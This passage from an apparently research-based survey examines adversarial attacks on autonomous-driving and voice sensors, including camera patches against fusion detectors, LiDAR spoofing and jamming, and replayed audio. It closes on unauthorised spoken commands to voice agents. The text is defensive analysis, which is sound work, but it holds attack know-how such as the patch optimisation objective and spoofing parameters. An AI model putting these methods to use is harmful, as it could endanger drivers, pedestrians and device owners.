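Cao and colleagues never tested a full-sized object on both sensors because they lost access to their test car partway through the project. Before that, they drove a LiDAR past a 3D-printed 75-centimetre cube, which Apollo's LiDAR detector missed in 107 of 108 scans. The same detector found a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99 scans. Later they put a small printed cone on a miniature paper road and recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR. The camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one of them found a normal cone at 19. All 20 positions lay within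 a 6-centimetre square, equivalent to a distance of 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, so the test provides little evidence of how the cone would work as a car approached.

In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo 5.0 at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none. The best defence tested, smoothing the sensor data with a median filter, lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66%, and an attacker who knew about the filter would probably get around it. Adding cameras and LiDARs at very different positions on the car might also help, since one shape would then have to work from several directions at once.

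### Fused models that rely too much on one sensor

An attacker may be able to mislead a system that combines a camera with LiDAR by targeting only the camera, even though LiDAR usually contributes more to three-dimensional detection. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six early-fusion models this way in *Fusion is Not Enough*, using printed patches that only the camera could detect.

They first worked out where in the picture each model was vulnerable. Most patch attacks fix the mask in advance, but here the program optimises the mask $M$ together with the pattern $p$:

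$$\min_{p,\,M}\;\mathrm{mean}\big(s(x',l)^2\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}\big(M^2\big),\qquad x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p$$

The scores $s$ are the model's confidence in each object, and $l$ is the unaltered LiDAR data. The first term rewards changes that hide objects, while the second penalises every part of the picture the mask uses. The mask therefore stays large only where a change has a strong effect. For four of the models, these places were mostly on the objects, but for the two versions of BEVFusion they were spread over the whole scene, including empty road.

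Cheng and colleagues then tried a patch on the road near a stationary car, meant to hide everything around it, and a patch on a single target object. The road columns give mean average precision over all objects, and the target columns give the model's confidence in the target:

| Model | Road patch: before | Road patch: after | Target patch: before | Target patch: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
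| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch on the target worked on every model. The average confidence of the six fused models fell from 0.728 to 0.156, which is only slightly better than the camera-only model's result. The road patch had almost no effect on four of the fused models, so the often-quoted fall from 0.824 to 0.353 is the worst case rather than a typical one. The camera-only model resisted the road patch but neither version of BEVFusion did, so fusion can leave a model less safe than one of its parts.

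For the physical test, the team photographed people crossing a road, with and without a printed patch, and inserted these pictures into 30 recorded frames without changing the LiDAR data. Average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Keeping the original LiDAR data is reasonable because a flat patch would hardly have changed it, but the experiment did not test a car with both sensors running.

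Tu and colleagues found that the object on the roof also sometimes made their detector report false cars far behind it. The detector projected LiDAR points onto the picture and attached image features to them. A distant point can land within a few pixels of the object's edge and may then pick up the object's features. The projection is also slightly off because a rotating LiDAR takes time to complete a scan, while the camera captures its picture at one instant. Retraining the detector on such objects, with extra layers to suppress noise in the image features, cut the attack's overall success rate on XENITH from 50% to 11% and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The retraining was much better at recovering hidden cars than at removing false ones.

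### What radar adds

Radar works in fog and darkness, so it is an obvious choice for a further check. The October 2026 paper *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five published models that combine radar with a camera, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. Each model was run by itself on recorded driving data rather than in a complete driving system. The attacks were simulated and affected one sensor at a time.

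Vertical motion blur, which sound can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, lowered both detectors' mean average precision by about 25% at its strongest. It also raised one depth model's average error to five times its normal level. The radar attacks had much smaller effects. Distance errors of 200% lowered the detectors' precision by 4% and 8% and raised the depth models' errors by 13% to 21%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' precision by no more than 3%.

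Much of this apparent robustness to radar attacks comes from how little the models use radar. Detectors of this type typically propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards most false radar points, but presumably also the real echo of a car that the camera missed, which is when radar would be most useful. All five are fusion models, so the results do not show whether a camera alone would have done worse.

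An attacker can also try to fool the camera, LiDAR and radar together. Khan and colleagues describe an attack by Zhu and others, which they list as white-box, that does this with physical objects, using reflective material such as metal foil to affect the radar. Cao and colleagues had already warned that radar might not defeat their attack, because an object's shape affects radar echoes too.

### Visible and infrared light

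Surveillance systems often pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The thermal camera barely detects ink that changes colour but not temperature, and the ordinary camera can't detect a warm pad under a shirt. A pattern meant to fool both has to work in two images formed by different physics. Dela Cruz and colleagues compare designing one to coordinated engineering aimed at the sensors rather than ordinary texture design. Researchers have nevertheless made single patches that work on both cameras, and clothing with heated parts that the wearer can switch on. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the cameras as a warning sign. That should catch a pattern made for one camera, but not one that fools both, because the cameras would then agree.

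Khan and colleagues propose a combined attack on a car, in which an infrared laser misleads the camera while LiDAR spoofing adds points that support the same false object. They tested it only in a digital simulation, where it created false objects with high confidence. Their conclusion that the threat is practical goes further than the evidence. The simulation shows that the fusion logic would accept matching false data, but not that anyone could aim two beams at a moving car and keep them consistent, or that the infrared would get past the camera's filter.

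### Classifying an attack on several sensors

A fused model reads several kinds of data, so "target modality" no longer identifies what the attacker did. Khan and colleagues give fusion a class of its own and record the attacked sensor separately, which places the frustum attack under fusion with LiDAR as its target. Keeping the two facts apart is sensible, and the route of entry can be added for each sensor:

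| Attack | Sensors the attacker acts on | Route | Fusion design tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cone (Cao and colleagues) | Camera and LiDAR | Object | Late |
| Coloured rooftop object (Tu and colleagues) | Camera and LiDAR | Object | Early |
| Frustum attack (Hallyburton and colleagues) | LiDAR | In-band injection | Early, late and camera-guided |
| Printed patches (Cheng and colleagues) | Camera | Object | Early |

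The simulated infrared and LiDAR attack would need a separate way to affect each sensor, because infrared light is outside the band an ordinary camera is designed to detect but within the band a LiDAR uses.

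## Which problems are peculiar to LiDAR and microphones?

LiDAR and microphones have problems of their own because of how they measure. A LiDAR has to distinguish its own light from other light of the same wavelength. A microphone adds up all the sound that reaches it, so several people's words arrive as one signal. Other problems affect attacks on every sensor. An attack computed for one model may fail on another, simulations leave things out, and a success rate averaged over frames may not show whether an error lasts.

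Cameras are easier to study than LiDAR or microphones because a person can look at the picture a detector received and often spot the adversarial patch. This is much harder with a LiDAR, which normally keeps one distance per pulse and discards the signal from which it calculated that distance. To check a microphone recording, a person has to play it through another loudspeaker or headphones, which changes the sound again.

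Camera tests are also cheaper, since many need only a printer and a phone. For their laser tests, Sato and colleagues needed a private road, protective goggles and people to keep bystanders away, and they ran the self-driving vehicle only at night.

LiDAR has the advantage of emitting its own light, so it can mark the signal and check for the mark in the echo. A microphone, or a camera in daylight, can't do this because it senses sound or light from other sources.

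### Recognising the LiDAR's own light

Existing pulse fingerprints appear to depend on the interval between two pulses, which an attacker can match by chance. A longer code would be harder to match, but Sato and colleagues argue that manufacturers can't make the code much longer. Doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power, which may harm people's eyes, and using power for authentication reduces the LiDAR's range.

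A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose eye safety limits the total energy of one measurement, the LiDAR divides it equally among $n$ pulses, and the receiver has to detect each pulse separately. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so the range becomes

$$R_n=\frac{R_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Two pulses reach 71% as far as one, and four reach half as far. These figures are approximate because real eye-safety limits also depend on pulse timing.

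Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, strengthened the code without adding pulses. Their LiDAR chip is designed to vary both the interval $\Delta t$ between two pulses and the ratio $r$ of their strengths. It accepts a pair of echoes with measured values $\Delta\hat t$ and $\hat r$ only if

$$|\Delta\hat t-\Delta t|\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|\hat r-r|\le\epsilon$$

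where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their strength, so the ratio survives the journey. This holds only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light, and a strong enough attacking laser might prevent that.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the prototype correctly measured 73% of the points under high-frequency removal with this check and none without it. However, Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip did not authenticate the pulses itself.

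The scheme also shortens the sensor's range, because the weaker pulse of each pair must still be detectable, and a pulse at half strength reaches only about 71% as far. It is still the best partial defense for pulsed LiDAR, since it makes the code harder to guess without adding pulses. The published test used only the standard attack, whose pulses don't imitate the changing ratio. A decisive test would run the check on the chip, outdoors and at a fixed eye-safe power, against an attacker who knows the scheme and varies the strength of the attacking pulses.

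### Recovering a scene from noise

Rejecting false pulses does not recover the real echo. Unlike cameras, LiDARs interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so according to Sato and colleagues each area probably has only one, with no second LiDAR as a backup.

Once a high-frequency removal attack has scattered the points, software that works on the point cloud can delete some of the noise but cannot restore the objects. The real echo is still present in the full waveform, the record of how much light reached the sensor at each moment, but the LiDAR normally discards this record after choosing the strongest peak.

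Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, recover the echo by comparing waveforms. Many LiDARs measure several directions at the same moment. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pulses in all these measurements, while real echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. A neural network labels each part of the waveform as background, real echo or attack. The software then removes the attack and chooses the strongest remaining peak:

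$$\hat A=\tilde A\odot(1-M)$$

$\tilde A$ is the waveform under attack, and $M$ is 1 wherever the network has detected an attacking pulse.

They tested the method on attacks simulated on the nuScenes recordings. A recovered point counted as correct if it lay within half a metre of the original. The last column gives mean average precision for the detector PointPillars:

| Condition | Points recovered | Detector's score |
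|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 3% | 0 |
| Defence, one direction at a time | 68% | 1 |
| Defence, four directions at once | 83% | 60 |
| Defence, five directions at once | 86% | 63 |
| No attack | – | 70 |

With one direction at a time, the network recovered two thirds of the points, but the detector found almost no objects. Presumably the remaining third contained enough noise to hide them. The share of points recovered is therefore a poor measure of safety.

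Yoshida and colleagues then used a real LiDAR that measures 96 directions at once and outputs its waveforms. Their network, trained only on simulated data, recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. They could not repeat the drives without an attack, so it is unclear whether a detector would have missed some of those vehicles anyway.

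This is the strongest published result on recovery, but the method may also create objects that are not there, and the team did not analyse such errors separately in the driving tests. They expect a car to switch the network on only after detecting an attack, and cite the detector in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) as at least 90% successful at cruising speed. Even with the network on, the car would have to slow down or find a safe place to stop. The next step would be to have a car drive using the recovered data during a real attack, and count the obstacles it misses and the times it brakes unnecessarily.

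### Frequency-modulated LiDAR

Frequency-modulated LiDAR avoids much of the problem because it responds only to light that closely matches its own laser in frequency and phase. If the laser's frequency rises at a steady rate $\gamma$, called the chirp rate, an echo delayed by $\tau$ produces the frequency difference $f_{beat}$, which gives the distance $d$:

$$f_{beat}=\gamma\tau,\qquad d=\frac{c\,f_{beat}}{2\gamma}$$

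Ordinary laser pulses do not produce a steady difference, so high-frequency removal should fail unless the light is strong enough to damage the receiver.

An attacker could try to copy the LiDAR's laser. *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption* (Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni, 2022) simulates an attacker who learns the laser's frequency and chirp rate over several scans and then sends a delayed copy. An object at 60 metres produced a frequency difference of 40 megahertz between the emitted and returning light. The attack added a much stronger signal at 60 megahertz, so the LiDAR placed the object at 90 metres.

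Such an attacker would have little control over the false distance. Rezaei and colleagues estimate its precision at about 27 metres, though their formula gives 30. The simulated attack could therefore hide an object's true position but not produce the outline of a car. By contrast, false shapes on the VLP-16, a pulsed LiDAR, shifted by only about 35 centimetres between scans.

One proposed defence is to change the chirp rate randomly from scan to scan. The attacker's copied chirp then no longer matches, and its energy spreads over many frequencies instead of forming a false peak. That energy still adds noise. With a 60% change in chirp rate, the signal-to-noise ratio was about ten times lower than without an attack. Distance errors grow with the square root of that factor, so the LiDAR would have to sweep a frequency range about 3.2 times as wide to keep its precision.

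*Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) points out that a frequency-modulated radar can detect an attack that changes only distance, because it also measures speed and the two measurements will be inconsistent. Frequency-modulated LiDAR can measure speed too, so an attacker would have to falsify distance and speed consistently.

Frequency modulation with random chirp rates is therefore a promising defense against laser spoofing, but the evidence comes from simulation, because Rezaei and colleagues had no commercial scanning LiDAR of this type. Someone would need to aim a tunable laser at a real one and check both its distance and speed readings. Mirrors and shaped objects would remain a threat, since they return the LiDAR's own light. Nonaka and colleagues also consider the technology still too expensive for much of the car market.

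### Realistic spoofing in benchmarks

A benchmark for LiDAR defences needs many recorded attacks, but recording laser attacks on every kind of street is difficult. Public driving datasets also store only the final points, so researchers cannot add an attack to the waveform directly. Yoshida and colleagues instead converted each recorded point back into a pulse at the corresponding time, then added attack pulses and noise. They used identical attack pulses for all directions measured at the same moment.

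Some settings in such a simulation determine how hard the problem is. The strength of the real echoes was set so that the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time and covered a full 90 degrees in front of the car. Attacks on the road are less uniform. In Sato and colleagues' tests at 60 km/h, the share of points removed varied from 87% to 100% with distance. The false wall had less than half as many points within 10 metres as at 20 to 30 metres, and the attack designed to get past fingerprinting sometimes missed a scan. A benchmark with a constant attack omits these gaps, which a tracker could use to keep following an object.

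The simulated data also depend on the original recordings. On KITTI, a network trained on nuScenes recovered 82% of points, compared with 90% for one trained on KITTI. On nuScenes, a network trained on KITTI recovered 59%, compared with 86% for one trained on nuScenes. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the network may partly rely on artefacts of their simulation, but their success with a real LiDAR is the best evidence so far that the simulation reproduces the main effect.

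A stricter check would rank several defences on the simulated benchmark and again on recordings of real attacks on the same LiDAR. If the two rankings differed, the benchmark would be leaving out something important.

### Why one LiDAR tells little about another

Most cameras produce similar grids of pixels, but LiDARs differ in ways that can decide whether an attack or a defence works at all. Guesmi and Shafique list these specifications, among others:

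| LiDAR | Wavelength | Scanning | Lasers fired at once | Minimum range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 905 nm | Rotating | 1 | 1 m |
| VLS-128 | 905 nm | Rotating | 8 | 0.5 m |
| Pixell | 905 nm | Flash | 3 | 0.1 m |
| OS1-32 | 865 nm | Rotating | 32 | 0.3 m |
| L515 | 860 nm | Moving micro-mirror | 1 | 0.25 m |
| XT32 | 905 nm | Rotating | 1 | 0 m |

An attacker's laser has to match the LiDAR's wavelength. The synchronised attack that moves points inside the minimum range works only on sensors that have a minimum range, and none is listed for the XT32. Waveform recovery needs a LiDAR that fires several lasers at once. Yoshida and colleagues consider it applicable to most modern LiDARs, but four of the six newer models that Guesmi and Shafique list fire one laser at a time.

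The scanning method also changes how much light an attacker needs. A flash LiDAR lights its whole field of view at once and can collect the attacker's light throughout a scan. A scanning LiDAR points at the attacker only briefly, and Rezaei and colleagues estimate that jamming it therefore takes more than 50 times as much optical power.

Even two LiDARs of the same model may differ. The wavelengths of two laser diodes from the same batch can differ by more than half a nanometre. That is a small difference for a pulsed LiDAR but a large one for an attacker trying to copy a frequency-modulated laser. The comparison of nine LiDARs by Sato's team is the best guide to differences between models. To find out how widely a result applies, researchers would have to repeat one attack on several units of each model and report the variation within and between models.

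### Telling live speech from replayed speech

Unlike a LiDAR sensor, a microphone emits no pulse that it could later recognise, so a voice system has to judge from the recording alone whether a person spoke or a loudspeaker played an altered file. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* reports the largest such test covered here, with almost 630,000 altered samples totalling 800 hours. The researchers altered audiobook recordings by 5,669 speakers to fool systems that verify a speaker's identity, then replayed most of the samples through three loudspeakers and re-recorded them with three phones.

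Their detector trains only on genuine speech, because future attackers may not repeat known attacks. It converts each recording into a point in an abstract space and finds a small sphere that contains most of the genuine recordings. It then classifies any new recording that falls outside the sphere as an attack.

The detector reached an equal error rate of 11.2%, so at one setting it would miss 11.2% of attacks and wrongly flag the same share of genuine recordings. An earlier method scored 19.8%. But if one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, the detector at that setting would raise about 126 false alarms for every attack it caught, so it could not block speech by itself.

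Genuine recordings also vary widely. The detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings but 19.9% of genuine speech from YouTube, which contains more noise and sometimes several voices. A simpler version trained only on audiobooks flagged 65.7% of the YouTube speech.

The genuine speech in the test came from these existing collections, not from people talking to the same phones. The detector may therefore have responded partly to the recording conditions rather than only to the attack. A better comparison would use the same phones and rooms for live speech, ordinary recordings played through loudspeakers and altered recordings played the same way. This would show whether the detector recognises the loudspeaker, the alteration or neither.

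### Measuring inaudibility

Researchers often define an inaudible change by a number. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, no sample may change by more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat a change within this limit as undetectable by ear. But its audibility depends on how loud the speech is. If the speech has peak amplitude $A$, the largest permitted change relative to it, in decibels, is

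$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.01}{A}$$

A perturbation with a peak of 0.01 is at −34 decibels relative to speech with a peak of 0.5. Relative to quiet speech with a peak of 0.05, it is at −14 decibels, which is much easier to hear. A limit on pixel change has a similar weakness for images, but anyone can at least view the result on a screen.

Whether people notice the sound of an attack also depends on their distance from the loudspeaker, the background noise and their age. If a phone is 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker and a person is 3 metres away, the sound would be about 20 decibels weaker at the person than at the phone in open air. For someone standing beside the loudspeaker, it may be louder than at the phone. Background noise can hide a change that would be obvious in a quiet room, and younger people can usually hear higher frequencies than older people.

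Studies also ask listeners different questions, such as whether anything sounded odd, whether two clips differed or whether they understood a command. An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a command in a foreign language may be easy to hear but hard to understand.

The masking threshold used by Qin and colleagues is the best numerical measure among these because it accounts for other sounds playing at the same moment. It still needs checking with listeners, in the room and at the volume where the attack works. They could hear altered and unaltered recordings in random order and say which was which. If listeners do only slightly better than chance, say 55% correct, detecting this reliably takes roughly 800 judgements, so a few dozen cannot establish that a sound is inaudible.

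### Reproducing a result with other equipment

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* shows that equipment can change the result of a speech attack even when the room stays the same. Attacks on the speaker verifier RawNet always succeeded when supplied as audio files. Over the air, their success rate averaged 33.5% and ranged from 22% to 48% across the nine pairs of loudspeaker and phone. On average, attacks succeeded more often through the mid-priced loudspeaker than through the most expensive one.

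Sensitivity to equipment also depends on the model. Attacks on another verifier, ECAPA, succeeded in nearly every trial with all nine pairs. The researchers attribute the difference to ECAPA's features, which are modelled on human hearing and survive replay better than those RawNet learns from the raw sound.

To improve the attack on RawNet, the researchers trained a neural network on 9,000 utterances and their replayed versions, so that it could imitate replay through particular pairs of loudspeakers and phones. Optimising the attack with this network doubled the average success rate to 66.9%, but the results still ranged from 40% to 84%. The network partly solves the problem for known devices, but this test does not show whether it would help with unfamiliar ones.

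All these recordings were made in one soundproof studio, at one distance and one angle. Testing the same nine pairs in four rooms at three distances would take 108 set-ups, and playing a single recording ten times in each would take 1,080 plays. Photographing one printed patch with nine phones is much less work. A result would be convincing if a second laboratory played the published files through its own equipment, in its own rooms, and got a success rate within a range the first laboratory had predicted.

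### Whose words are instructions?

A voice agent has to determine whether a sentence came from someone authorized to instruct it and whether that person meant it as an instruction. Neither is obvious from a microphone's single audio stream. A camera-based agent has a similar problem with printed instructions, but a sign has a location in the image, and the user can often read the sign too.

The voice-separating filter by Liu and colleagues blocks a request only if the second voice is loud enough, differs from the main one and says something meaningful. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so visitors can use the device too.

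False alarms depended almost entirely on the surroundings. The defence blocked no harmless commands in station noise, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus, 1.5% in a park, 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. Unlike traffic, a meeting has several other speakers, and their ordinary conversation passes all three checks.

The opposite error occurs when the attacker sounds like the user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is less reliable against a replay of the user's voice or a good clone of it. A replay detector could help, but judging by the error rates above, it would probably miss some attacks. Even perfect speaker recognition would not be enough, because a user may read a suspicious message aloud without wanting the agent to obey it.

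Separating the voices is the best partial defence in quiet places and against attackers who do not have a copy of the user's voice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before risky actions. A tap on the screen would be safer than a spoken "yes", which an attacker could also play. A realistic trial would place the agent in a home or office with several authorised users, give the attacker a clone of one user's voice, and count the false orders the agent carries out and the genuine ones it refuses.
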